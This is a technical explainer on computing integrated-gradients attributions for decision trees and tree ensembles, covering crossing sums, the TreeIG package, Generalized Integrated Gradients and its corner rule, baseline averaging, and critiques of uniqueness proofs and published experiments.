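If $t$ lies between 0 and 1, the path crosses the threshold on its way from the baseline to the explained input. Number the crossings in order, and let $i_q$ be the feature that crosses its threshold at crossing $q$ and $\Delta_q$ the change in the model's output there. The partial derivative with respect to that feature contributes $\Delta_q/(x_{i_q}-x'_{i_q})$ to the integral in the IG formula. The formula then multiplies by $x_{i_q}-x'_{i_q}$, which leaves $\Delta_q$. The attribution of feature $i$ is therefore

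$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_{q\,:\;i_q=i}\Delta_q$$

When the path between the two inputs crosses a split threshold, the crossing sum credits the jump in the model's output to that threshold's feature. A feature with the same value in both inputs never crosses a threshold, so it gets zero credit.

Completeness again follows by telescoping. The output doesn't change between crossings, so the value after one crossing is also the value before the next, and the jumps add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Decision-path attributions telescope too, but the sum over crossings adds changes in the model's output rather than in training means.

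For the two-feature tree, $x_1$ crosses its threshold at $t=0.3$, but the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is also 0.3 and still below its threshold. The output jumps to 1 when $x_2$ crosses at $t=0.6$. Integrated gradients therefore gives attributions of (0, 1), whereas the baseline Shapley values are (½, ½).

Swapping the explained input and the baseline reverses the signs of the attributions. On the path from (1, 1) to (0, 0), $x_2$ falls below 0.6 first, at $t=0.4$. The output drops from 1 to 0 there, so $x_2$ gets −1. The output is already 0 when $x_1$ falls below 0.3 at $t=0.7$, so $x_1$ gets 0.

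### Three versions of the rule

Merrill and colleagues, who worked on loan underwriting at ZestFinance, stated the rule in 2019 as part of a method for models that combine trees with smooth components. Their uniqueness theorem adds several axioms to the familiar ones. The most important is locality, which requires attributions to depend only on the model's outputs near the path. Baseline Shapley values violate locality because they use hybrid inputs such as (1, 0), which can be far from the path.

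A year later, Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) from the same company (by then called Zest AI) published a practical algorithm for trees in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*. In June 2026, Hentschel derived the same rule from distributional derivatives in *TreeIG* and released a Python package. Hentschel credits Merrill and colleagues with the basic observation but does not cite the algorithm by Ward and colleagues.

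### Finding the crossings

Ward and colleagues find the crossings by cutting the path into pieces as it passes down the tree:

1. The program starts at the root with the whole path, from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$.
2. At each split, it checks which branch each end of the current piece would take. If both take the same branch, the whole piece moves down that branch.
3. If they take different branches, the program cuts the piece where it crosses the threshold and sends each part down its own branch. It follows the part nearer the baseline first.
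4. At a leaf, the program records the leaf's score, where the piece ends, and which feature's threshold caused the cut there.

The result is a list of scores in the order the path meets them. The difference between each score and the next is a jump, and the feature whose split threshold lies between them gets the credit.

In tree A, the root cuts the path at 0.3, and the first piece reaches a leaf with score 0. The second piece goes to the split on $x_2$, which cuts it at 0.6 into pieces with scores 0 and 1. The jump is therefore 0 at the $x_1$ threshold and 1 at the $x_2$ threshold. In tree B, the root cuts the path at 0.6 into pieces with scores 0 and 1. The second piece isn't cut again because $x_1$ already passes its test there, so $x_2$ again gets 1. The order of the splits doesn't matter because the crossing sum uses only the function's outputs along the line.

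The printed pseudocode contains mistakes, so the description in words is a better guide for implementing the algorithm. The pseudocode swaps the weights of the baseline and the input being explained, sends both parts of a cut piece down the same branch, and records the leaf's own feature instead of the one that caused the cut.

The recursion visits only the leaves that the path passes through. In the worst case that is every leaf in the tree, but usually it is far fewer.

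TreeIG starts from the splits instead. For each split on a feature that differs between the two inputs, the program calculates the $t$ at which the path crosses the threshold and discards the split if $t$ is outside the range from 0 to 1. It then checks whether the path is inside the split's node just before the crossing. In tree B, $x_1$ reaches its threshold at $t=0.3$, but the path is then in the leaf for $x_2<0.6$, outside the $x_1$ split's node, so the program discards that crossing. For each remaining crossing, it subtracts the output just before the crossing from the output just after.

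For a raw score, a program can apply either procedure to each tree separately and add the results. For a probability, the effect of a jump in one tree depends on the total score at that moment, so the program must merge the crossings from all the trees into one ordered list, keep a running total, and convert it to a probability after each crossing. Suppose the raw score rises from 0 to 2 when income crosses a threshold, and then from 2 to 4 when debt does. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 and then to 0.98, so income gets 0.38 and debt gets 0.10, although their jumps in the raw score are equal.

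This is a practical advantage over Shapley values, which are #P-hard to compute exactly on the probability scale. Hentschel applies the same idea to prediction errors. If $\ell$ is the squared error of the prediction, each crossing changes $\ell$, and the negative of that change measures how much the feature improved the fit.

### Yes-or-no features

The straight-line path can pass through values that have no meaning, such as 0.4 for a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1. Hentschel argues that this matters less for trees than for smooth models, because a tree's output changes only at thresholds. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same predictions for real inputs, and the feature gets credit for the jump wherever in that range the threshold lies.

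That is true for a feature that acts alone, but not for features that interact. If both features in the two-feature tree were yes-or-no, swapping the thresholds 0.3 and 0.6 would not change the prediction for any real input, but it would change the attributions from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The attributions would therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of the fitted tree. Software usually places thresholds for yes-or-no features at 0.5. From a baseline of zeros, all the yes-or-no features that change then cross their thresholds at the same point on the path, so the crossing sum needs an extra rule to divide the jump among them.

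### Finding jumps without access to the tree

Hentschel also describes a version that needs only the model's predictions. In the first pass, the program evaluates the model at a series of points along the path and notes the intervals in which the output changes. These changes add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ however few points the program uses, but they don't show which features caused them, because all the features change at the same time.

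The second pass finds which feature caused each jump. For each interval where the output changed, the program starts from the beginning of the interval and moves one feature at a time to its value at the end. If only one feature changes the output, that feature gets the whole jump. With $M$ intervals, $Q$ jumps and $n$ features, this takes about $M+Qn$ model evaluations for each explained input. The program can also test features in groups and repeatedly halve the group, which can reduce the search for one jump among 292 features from 292 evaluations to about 9.

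If the intervals are too long, the attributions can be wrong. For the two-feature tree, suppose the program evaluates only the two ends of the path. The output changes from 0 to 1, but moving either feature alone leaves it at 0, so the program needs a convention such as an equal split, which gives (½, ½). If the program also evaluates the midpoint, it finds that the jump is in the second half of the path. $x_1$ has already passed its test by then, so only moving $x_2$ changes the output, and the program correctly returns (0, 1).

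Hentschel therefore recommends bisecting each interval where the output changes until only one feature is responsible. But this can still miss jumps that cancel. Consider a tree that outputs 1 when $x_1\ge 0.3$ and $x_2<0.4$, and 0 otherwise. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises to 1 at 0.3 and returns to 0 at 0.4, so the correct attributions are (1, −1). A program that checks only the points 0, 0.5 and 1 along the path gets an output of 0 each time, finds no interval to bisect, and returns (0, 0). Both answers satisfy completeness, so checking the sum of the attributions would not reveal the error.

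### Why numerical integration fails

Before these methods, the obvious way to apply IG to a tree was to estimate its slope from finite differences, since the computed derivative would be zero. A program moves a feature slightly and divides the change in output by the size of the move. It does this at equally spaced points on the path and averages the results, just as a standard Riemann sum averages a neural network's gradients.

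Each estimate covers only a short window around its point. If no threshold lies in the window, the estimated slope is zero. If one does, the estimate is very large, and the sum uses it as the slope for the whole interval between neighboring points.

For example, suppose there are 100 points and each window covers a thousandth of the path, so the windows together cover a tenth of it. The sum then misses a randomly placed jump nine times out of ten, and otherwise counts it at ten times its true size. The average over many random positions is correct, but any single estimate is badly wrong. Adding points helps reliably only when the windows cover nearly the whole path.

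Hentschel tested this on a tree with one feature and five thresholds, where the output rose by exactly 1 along the path:

| Points on the path | Riemann estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 1.155 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 1.155 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 1.008 | 0.008 |

With five points, no window contained a threshold. The error did not fall below 1% until about 1,000 points were used, while the crossing sum adds up only five jumps.

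The failure was much worse on a realistic model. Hentschel trained boosted trees to predict the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features, which became 292 after each category got its own yes-or-no column. The baseline was the mean of every column. The table shows how far the attributions were from adding up, as a fraction of the difference between the two predictions:

| Method | Houses explained | Median error | 95th percentile | Time (s) |
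|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIG | 2,930 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0082 |
| Riemann sum, 20 points | 100 | 1.00 | 8.46 | 54 |
| Riemann sum, 200 points | 100 | 4.45 | 22.66 | 549 |
| Riemann sum, 1,000 points | 100 | 0.86 | 6.34 | 2,764 |

With 20 points, the median error was 1.00, as expected if the sum often missed every jump. With 200 points, the error was larger, as happens when a few jumps fall inside the windows and are counted as larger than they are. Even with 1,000 points, the typical error was almost as large as the total that the attributions should add up to.

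The TreeIG time covers all 2,930 houses and the Riemann sum times cover only 100, so they are not directly comparable. Per house, the 1,000-point sum took 28 seconds and TreeIG took about 3 millionths of a second, a ratio of roughly ten million. Hentschel's text gives a ratio of about 2,700, which doesn't match these timings.

The ratio is also this large partly because the competing method is very inefficient. Estimating a slope for each of 292 features at 1,000 points takes at least 292,000 model evaluations per house. If a path had 50 jumps, the version without tree access would need about 15,600 evaluations with the same number of points.

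TreeIG has zero error in this test because the crossing sum satisfies completeness by construction. The test shows that numerical integration is unusable for this model, but it does not show that the crossing sum gives each feature the right share.

### Does the crossing sum approach smooth IG?

People often use boosted trees to approximate a smooth relationship. One might therefore hope that, as the trees fit the relationship better, their crossing sums approach the IG attributions of the smooth function. Hentschel tested this with

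$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sin x_1+\tfrac12x_2^2+\tfrac34x_1x_2$$

and the baseline (0, 0). The IG attributions have exact formulas, $\sin x_1+\tfrac38x_1x_2$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12x_2^2+\tfrac38x_1x_2$ for $x_2$. Hentschel trained boosted models of increasing size on noise-free values of $f$ and compared their crossing sums with these formulas at 1,000 random inputs. The errors below are root mean squares:

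| Boosted model | Prediction error | Error for $x_1$ | Error for $x_2$ | Mean crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trees, depth 1 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 100 trees, depth 2 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 29.0 |
| 200 trees, depth 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 89.9 |
| 200 trees, depth 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 140.0 |

The attributions improved along with the predictions, and for the largest model their correlation with the exact values was 0.99 for both features. The crossing sum is fast because it includes only the splits that a path crosses. The largest model can have 3,000 splits, but the average path crossed only 140 of them (last column).

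However, this test can't distinguish IG from baseline Shapley. The only interaction in the function is the product $\tfrac34x_1x_2$, which both methods divide equally when the baseline is (0, 0), so the baseline Shapley value of $x_1$ is also $\sin x_1+\tfrac38x_1x_2$. Ward and colleagues had already shown that the two methods agree for sums of one-feature functions and two-feature products. Replacing the product with $x_1x_2^2$ would distinguish them, because at (1, 1) IG gives ⅓ of that term to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$, while baseline Shapley gives ½ to each.

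Hentschel claims that crossing sums converge to smooth IG in general as the trees' boxes get smaller. The simulation supports this for one function, but accurate predictions alone don't guarantee convergence. For example, IG gives (1, 1) for $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). A tree can approximate $f$ on a grid of small boxes, with each $x_2$ threshold slightly after the matching $x_1$ threshold. The path then alternates between crossing $x_1$ and $x_2$ thresholds, moving through a thin strip after each $x_1$ crossing.

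If each thin strip on the path gets the same score as the box before it, the output doesn't change when $x_1$ crosses a threshold and makes a double-sized jump when $x_2$ crosses one. With smaller boxes, the tree's predictions get as close to $x_1+x_2$ as desired at every input, but its attributions stay close to (0, 2). Training is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, and in a large ensemble the irregularities tend to average out. But good accuracy on test data doesn't rule out such attribution errors for a particular input.

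### Averaging over baselines

A crossing sum explains the difference from a single baseline, which can be an arbitrary choice. For neural networks, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed averaging IG over baselines drawn from the data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\bigr]$$

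Erion and colleagues call the result expected gradients. They made the change partly because black pixels receive no attribution when the baseline image is black, since they don't change along the path. They compared the two methods on 18 measures using synthetic data, and expected gradients did better on 17, though usually by a small margin.

When averaged over baselines, the attributions sum to the prediction for the explained input minus the average prediction over those baselines, as interventional Shapley values do.

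For a neural network, a program can estimate expected gradients by repeatedly drawing a random baseline and a random point on its path, then computing one gradient per draw. This method returns zero for a tree. A tree needs a full crossing sum for each baseline, but each sum is exact, so the only error comes from sampling the baselines. Ward and colleagues point out that the uncertainty is easy to estimate because the result is a plain average of separate calculations. A program can add baselines until the average is precise enough.

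In the two-feature tree, suppose the baselines are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the decision-path example. For the explained input (1, 1), the crossing sums are:

| Baselines | Share | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail both tests, $x_1$ crosses last | 2.6% | 1 | 0 |
| Fail both tests, $x_2$ crosses last | 15.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Pass only $x_1$ | 42% | 0 | 1 |
| Pass only $x_2$ | 12% | 1 | 0 |
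| Pass both | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.146 | 0.574 |

The baseline (0, 0.5) belongs to the first row. From there, $x_2$ crosses its threshold at $t=0.2$ and $x_1$ at $t=0.3$, so $x_1$ gets the credit. The interventional Shapley values on the same data are (0.21, 0.51), because they divide the credit equally in the first two rows. Both sets of attributions sum to 0.72.

Averaging attributions over baselines generally gives a different result from using the average baseline. The mean input here is (0.5, 0.5), which passes the $x_1$ test but not the $x_2$ test. With that baseline, the attributions are (0, 1), which sum to 1 instead of 0.72. The Ames test had the same limitation, because its attributions explained the difference from the prediction at the mean input, not from the average prediction.

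To correct this mismatch, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives most weight to baselines whose predictions are close to the average outcome, and adjusts the weights so that the baselines' weighted mean prediction equals that average exactly. In a smooth example with two features, using only baselines with the average prediction reduced the variance of attributions across baselines by a factor of 3.8, so about a quarter as many sampled baselines would give the same precision.

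This weighting doesn't change the result for the two-feature tree, because the weights depend only on the predictions and the tree predicts only 0 or 1. To reach the average of 0.28, baselines with output 1 must have a total weight of 28%, which is already their share of the data. The method can matter for an ensemble with many different predictions, but it assumes that people want a comparison with the average. For a rejected loan application, Hentschel also suggests using accepted applications as baselines.

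*FRInGe* (2026) cites a similar choice in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than using a baseline of zeros.

### What the software covers

According to its PyPI page, the Python package *TreeIG* (version 0.2.2, September 2026) computes exact crossing sums for several scikit-learn regressors and boosted models, and for XGBoost and LightGBM. It also accepts sets of weighted baselines. For classifiers, the exact method explains the raw score.

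The package accepts only finite numbers as inputs and doesn't support missing values or splits on unordered categories. This limitation comes partly from the method. There is no straight line from an income of 40,000 to a missing income, or from "teacher" to "nurse", so there is no crossing time. Interventional Shapley values don't have this problem because they only use a feature's value from one input or the other. An analyst can avoid it by adding yes-or-no columns, but then the position of the thresholds is arbitrary.

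Models that the exact version doesn't support, such as CatBoost with numeric inputs, can use a numerical fallback that doesn't read the tree. According to PyPI, a small completeness error doesn't prove that the fallback has divided the credit correctly. This is the same problem as with the canceling jumps described above.

The exact version also excludes random forest classifiers, even though their probabilities are additive across trees in scikit-learn. The documentation quoted in the scikit-learn mailing list's *random forests and multil-class probability* defines a forest's probability as the mean of its trees' probabilities, each of which is the share of a class in a leaf. Hentschel justifies the exclusion by writing that models that average probabilities lack an additive score, and an earlier version of the PyPI page states that probabilities are not additive across trees. This is true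 of boosted classifiers, which add raw scores and then apply a nonlinear function, but it is wrong for scikit-learn's random forests, which apply no such function.

A forest that averages its trees' outputs can be attributed exactly by computing the crossing sum for each tree and averaging the results. In the scikit-learn source code distributed by Debian, forest classifiers and regressors both average their trees this way, but of the two, TreeIG accepts the regressors. Forests that count votes are also additive, because each vote is a leaf score of 0 or 1. Merrill and colleagues had already included random forests among the models their method covers.

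Users can apply the numerical fallback to a forest classifier, but by default it explains the log odds, not the probability. The log odds of a probability of 0 are infinite, so the user has to replace zeros with a small positive number. Going from a probability of 0 to 0.5 then adds 6.9 to the log odds if that number is 0.001, and 13.8 if it is 0.000001. The package also has an option to explain the probability directly, which avoids this arbitrary choice.

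## When several thresholds are crossed at once, and when trees are combined with smooth models

The crossing sum credits each jump to the feature whose threshold the path crosses, but it doesn't determine how to divide a jump when the path crosses the thresholds of two or more features at the same point. Suppose both thresholds in the two-feature tree are 0.5 instead of 0.3 and 0.6. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then crosses both thresholds at (0.5, 0.5), where the output jumps from 0 to 1.

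Smoothing doesn't settle the question either, because the attributions depend on where the ramps are placed. If a ramp centered on 0.5 replaces each condition, IG gives (0.5, 0.5). If the ramp for $x_1$ ends at 0.5 and the ramp for $x_2$ starts there, IG gives (0, 1). If the ramp for $x_1$ starts half a width before the ramp for $x_2$, IG gives (0.125, 0.875). These results don't depend on the width of the ramps, and all three smoothed functions approach the same tree as the ramps get narrower.

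### The corner rule

Merrill and colleagues fill this gap with Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG), their extension of IG to functions with jumps. Near the corner, the two thresholds separate four regions, one for each combination of features that have crossed their thresholds. GIG evaluates the model at a point in each region, such as (0.499, 0.501), and applies the Shapley formula to the four outputs, counting a feature as present once it has crossed its threshold.

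Ward and colleagues describe the same rule as an average over tiny detours around the corner, each crossing the thresholds one at a time in a different order. In the example, the output is 1 only where both features have crossed their thresholds, so each feature gets ½.

If the threshold for $x_2$ moves from 0.5 to 0.501, $x_2$ crosses last and the attributions become (0, 1). If it moves to 0.499, they become (1, 0). Small changes to the explained input have the same effect. With both thresholds at 0.5, the input (1, 0.99) gives (0, 1) and the input (1, 1.01) gives (1, 0), although the tree treats the two inputs identically. No rule for ties can remove this instability, because it also occurs when the thresholds are crossed one at a time, just to either side of the tie. The baseline Shapley values are (½, ½) in all these cases. In a large ensemble with many different thresholds, the swings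 partly average out.

Hentschel considers simultaneous crossings rare and writes that there is no canonical rule for them. Dividing the jump equally is a simple convention, but it violates linearity. Suppose one tree adds 2 when $x_1$ reaches 0.5 and another adds 1 when $x_2$ reaches 0.5. Explaining the trees separately gives (2, 1), while dividing the ensemble's jump of 3 equally gives (1.5, 1.5). The corner rule gives (2, 1) in both cases.

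A corner can also affect the attributions when the output never changes along the path. For example, a tree might output 1 when $x_1\ge 0.5$ and $x_2<0.5$, and 0 otherwise. Its output is 0 along the whole diagonal but 1 in the region where only $x_1$ has crossed its threshold, so the corner rule gives (½, −½). A program that checks only for changes in the output along the path would miss this corner, so the algorithm by Merrill and colleagues checks every point where the path meets a threshold.

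Ward and colleagues' published algorithm skips corners. They point out that $k$ tied features create $2^k$ regions, and suggest sampling. For a raw score, sampling is unnecessary because the leaf rule of interventional TreeSHAP can compute the attributions exactly without listing the regions. This works because the corner rule gives the baseline Shapley values for two points, just before and just after the corner.

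### How often thresholds tie

With continuous features, ties occur only by coincidence. Merrill and colleagues report, without naming the datasets, that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. The share of explanations affected could be much larger, because a single path can cross many thresholds. In Hentschel's largest simulated model, the average path crossed 140. If each path contained one tie, only about 7 crossings in a thousand would be ties, but every explanation would depend on the tie rule.

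Several thresholds can realistically be crossed at once when a model uses yes-or-no features, because all those that differ between the two inputs reach their usual threshold of 0.5 halfway along the path. Changing an occupation from "teacher" to "nurse" switches one column off and another on, which creates a tie if the model uses both columns. A count can also cross its threshold at that point, as when the number of jobs changes from 0 to 3 and the threshold is 1.5.

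If every feature is yes-or-no, the path has a single corner, and the regions around it give the same outputs as the hybrid inputs in a Shapley calculation. GIG therefore returns exactly the baseline Shapley values. For example, the changed disease-risk model from earlier outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for Cough alone and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both symptoms and a baseline with neither, GIG attributes 40 to Fever and 50 to Cough.

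Ward and colleagues present this agreement as a strength of GIG, because Shapley values suit all-or-nothing features, since a player either joins a team or doesn't. But the methods agree only when the thresholds are at the same relative position. With thresholds of 0.4 for Fever and 0.5 for Cough, the attributions would be 0 for Fever and 90 for Cough.

Adding continuous features also breaks the agreement, because the corner rule holds them at their halfway values. Suppose a tree approves applicants who have a job, no bankruptcy and an income of at least 30,000. The baseline is an unemployed person with a bankruptcy and an income of 20,000, and the explained applicant passes all three tests with an income of 60,000. Income crosses its threshold a quarter of the way along the path, before the other two features cross theirs, so income gets 0 and the other two get ½ each. If the tree required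 50,000 instead, income would cross last and get all the credit. The baseline Shapley values are ⅓ each in both cases.

The corner rule also brings back unrealistic hybrid inputs. *Introducing Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG)* (Budzik, 2020) argues that GIG avoids unrealistic assumptions about the data, and lists the twelve most important features in a credit model. Four of them concern bankruptcy, including whether the applicant has ever filed for bankruptcy and whether they have a Chapter 7 bankruptcy (one type of filing). Comparing an applicant who has a Chapter 7 bankruptcy with one who has never filed changes both features at once. The corner rule then evaluates the model for someone who has a Chapter 7 bankruptcy but has never filed for bankruptcy. The inputs stay close to the path, with values such as 0.499 and 0.501, but a tree treats these as 0 and 1.

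Using the average input as the baseline avoids most ties, as in Hentschel's test on Ames house prices. A yes-or-no column with mean $p$ below 0.5 then moves from $p$ to 1 and crosses 0.5 at

$$t=\frac{0.5-p}{1-p}$$

When the baseline is the average of the data, the order in which yes/no features cross their thresholds depends on how common each "yes" is. Suppose a tree's output rises only for houses with two features, and 40% of houses have the first and 10% the second. On the straight path from the average to a house with both, the features cross their thresholds of 0.5 at 17% and 44% of the way. The rarer feature crosses last, when the output rises, so it gets all the credit, although the tree treats the two alike.

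### Symmetry depends on the tie rule

For trees, the symmetry axiom constrains only how ties are divided. It applies only to interchangeable features that have the same starting value and the same final value, so they stay equal along the whole straight-line path. Whenever one reaches a threshold where the function can change, the other reaches a matching threshold at the same time. A program that gives every tied jump to the feature in the earlier column would return (1, 0) for the tree with both thresholds at 0.5, which violates symmetry. Equal division and the corner rule both satisfy the axiom.

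The standard proof that IG preserves symmetry, in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021), applies only to Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change has an upper limit, and only if the function is differentiable at almost every point on the path. A function with a jump isn't Lipschitz, so the proof doesn't cover it. Even a continuous function can fail the differentiability condition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the partial derivatives don't exist at any point, so IG is undefined.

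### Trees inside a larger model

GIG also covers models that combine trees with smooth components. Budzik describes a credit model in which four XGBoost models and two neural networks feed their scores into another neural network. If the final model only added the scores, a program could use crossing sums for the trees and ordinary IG for the networks, then add the results, because attributions would be linear. This method fails when the final step is nonlinear, as it does for probabilities.

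The same difficulty arises when a lender converts scores to ranks. Merrill and colleagues explain that lenders often want to approve a fixed percentage of applicants, so a lender has to explain an applicant's rank, which is a nonlinear function of the score.

GIG handles such models by separating the gradual changes along the path from the jumps:

1. Between crossings, the trees' scores are constant and the rest of the model is smooth, so the program applies ordinary IG to each stretch.
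2. At each crossing, the program evaluates the final model twice at the same input, once with the trees' scores from just before the crossing and once with those from just after. The difference goes to the feature that crossed. If several features cross together, the program applies the corner rule to the final model's output.

For example, let $T$ be the two-feature tree with its original thresholds, 0.3 and 0.6, and let $N(x)=(x_1+x_2)/2$ stand in for a neural network's score. The final model squares their sum:

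$$F(x)=\bigl(T(x)+N(x)\bigr)^2$$

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the network's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the tree's score jumps from 0 to 1 when $x_2$ crosses at 0.6. The partial derivative of $F$ with respect to either feature is $T+N$, so the two features share the gradual changes equally:

| Part of the path | Change in $F$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
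| Jump at 0.6 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| From 0.6 to 1 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Total | 4.00 | 0.90 | 3.10 |

The tree's score rises by only 1, but $F$ jumps from $0.6^2$ to $1.6^2$ because the network's score is already 0.6. Ordinary IG would omit this jump and return (0.90, 0.90), which sums to 1.80 instead of 4. This error is easier to overlook than the zeros that IG gives for a tree alone, because the attributions look plausible.

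Completeness requires the credit for a jump to be the difference between the values on its two sides, as in the original paper. Budzik's article describes the credit as the average of those values. In this example the average is 1.46, which would make the attributions sum to 3.26.

Baseline Shapley values need only a model's outputs and satisfy the basic axioms for any model, including models like $F$, for which they are (2, 2). Merrill and colleagues' claim that only GIG can soundly explain such models is therefore too strong. GIG's advantage, as with probabilities, is speed, since it needs only a single pass along the path, plus extra evaluations at any corners.

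For models that only add their components' scores, users can compute each component's attributions with Hentschel's companion package UnifiedIG, which offers one interface for tree models and smooth models. Linearity allows them to add the resulting attributions as long as both outputs are on the same scale.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Merrill and colleagues claim that GIG is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and four further axioms:

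- Strong symmetry: exchanging the roles of two features in a continuous model exchanges their attributions.
- Locality: attributions depend only on the model's outputs near the path.
- Constant features: a feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero.
- Reversal: swapping the baseline and the explained input changes the sign of every attribution.

The proof uses locality to treat each crossing point separately, and the dummy axiom to give credit only to the features that cross there. If the output is nonzero only after all of these features have crossed, they share the jump equally by symmetry. Linearity extends this result to every other pattern of outputs around the crossing point, much as in Shapley's proof. The reversal axiom determines the weights when a path starts or ends exactly on a threshold.

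As printed, however, the symmetry, completeness and constant-features axioms contradict each other, because the paper's version of symmetry omits the condition that the two features have equal values in both inputs. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the constant-features axiom gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0, and completeness then gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1, but the printed symmetry axiom requires the two attributions to be equal.

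Restoring the missing condition removes the contradiction but leaves a gap in the proof, because features that tie at a corner usually have different thresholds and values. One way to fill the gap is to add affine scale invariance, an axiom that requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change. Each crossing feature can then be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 along the path, which gives the tied thresholds the same value, so symmetry applies. GIG satisfies this axiom too, so the corner weights still hold.

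The theorem also depends on the straight-line path. Merrill and colleagues rely on the argument by Sundararajan and colleagues that only this path preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample, a method that uses a straight path when two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, and a curved path otherwise. This method preserves symmetry because the symmetry axiom applies only in the first case.

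Strengthening the symmetry axiom isn't enough to single out IG's straight-line path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered a version that also covers features with unequal values, and constructed a method that satisfies it but differs from IG for one pair of inputs and its mirror image. From (1, 0) to (2, 1), the method changes $x_1$ completely before it changes $x_2$. They proved that symmetry and affine scale invariance together single out the straight line among paths on which no feature reverses direction. Their theorems cover smooth functions and neural networks, not trees.

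Merrill and colleagues also rely on a 1974 game theory result for the uniqueness of IG for smooth models. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) criticizes similar proofs for borrowing cost-sharing theorems that don't carry over directly to models, where attributions can be negative.

The choice of path can reverse the result for a tree. In the two-feature tree with its original thresholds, changing $x_2$ first and then $x_1$ gives (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). Budzik's article describes GIG as "entirely determined by mathematics", but later in 2020 Budzik, Ward and Kamkar wrote that uniqueness claims are irrelevant to most applications of machine learning. They argued that people should interpret attributions in light of the path. This is a more useful way to think about the theorem, which shows how to extend IG to jumps once someone has a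 reason to use the straight line.

Finally, the theorem requires every border to be perpendicular to an axis. Ordinary trees meet this requirement, but trees that split on combinations of features, such as $x_1+x_2\ge 1$, don't. The requirement also fails when a lender applies a cutoff to a neural network's score, because the border between approval and refusal is then usually curved. For a path that meets one such border at a time, Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing the credit according to the direction perpendicular to the border, but their uniqueness proof doesn't cover this.

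### The moons and forest-cover demonstrations

Merrill and colleagues first tested GIG on the moons dataset, two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. They added a third feature to 20,000 points and trained three XGBoost classifiers, each with 25 trees of depth 6, to predict which crescent a point belonged to. The third feature was pure noise for one classifier, the correct answer for another, and an equal mixture of the two for the last. As expected, GIG gave the feature essentially no credit when it was noise, some when it was a mixture, and all the credit when it was the answer.

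This experiment is a useful check for programming errors but a weak test of the method. When the third feature is the answer, splitting on other features wouldn't improve the trees, so any method that satisfies the dummy axiom would pass. Baseline Shapley values should also pass the other two versions. The experiment doesn't test the corner rule, because the two original features are continuous and ties would be very rare. It also doesn't test the treatment of mixed models, because the models contain no smooth component.

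The second demonstration used real data on forest cover, with features such as elevation, soil type and distance to roads. Merrill and colleagues trained a forest of 100 randomized trees and a neural network, then combined their outputs in four ways, using linear models and further neural networks. They also converted scores to approximate ranks, which changed the order of the features. In the neural network, for example, vertical distance to water rose from ninth to fifth place.

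The choice of final model also affected feature importance. Distance to roads was the most important feature in both of the combined models with rank outputs that the paper compares. Distance to fire points was 43% as important as distance to roads with the linear combination, and 64% as important with the neural-network combination.

These results show that GIG can produce attributions for a nonlinear combination of trees and networks, but not that the attributions are correct, because nobody knows the correct ones for these models. For this experiment, the paper also reports no comparison with another method, no completeness errors and no running times. The soil types and wilderness areas are yes-or-no columns, so many comparisons between real locations would involve corners, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened or how much another tie rule would have changed the results.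 A separate comparison with TreeSHAP used only two continuous features.

The researchers had a commercial interest in GIG because their employer sold credit models. Budzik, the company's chief technology officer, promoted the method as a way for lenders to use complex models and still explain decisions to consumers and regulators. This makes independent tests on mixed models valuable, especially tests on data with many yes-or-no features, which are common in credit data.

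## Estimating the gradient of the function a tree approximates

The crossing sum explains a tree's steps exactly, but sometimes the steps are only a by-product of using a tree. A forest fitted to house sales may predict a jump in price at 143 square meters that doesn't exist in real prices. An economist using the forest may want to know how prices change with floor area, not where the thresholds are. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (Wycoff, 2024) estimates the gradient of the underlying smooth function from numbers already available in a fitted tree, and uses that estimate in IG.

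### A slope from each split

Suppose a node contains houses of 100 to 200 square meters, and the mean prices in its two branches are 300,000 and 400,000 dollars. Wycoff estimates the slope at a split on feature $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{left}})}{u_i-l_i}$$

where $\mu_{\text{left}}$ and $\mu_{\text{right}}$ are the mean target values in the two branches, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the node's limits along the feature. Here the slope is 2 × 100,000 / 100, or 2,000 dollars per square meter. The factor of 2 is needed because, if floor areas are spread evenly, the average areas in the two branches differ by half the node's width, wherever the threshold lies.

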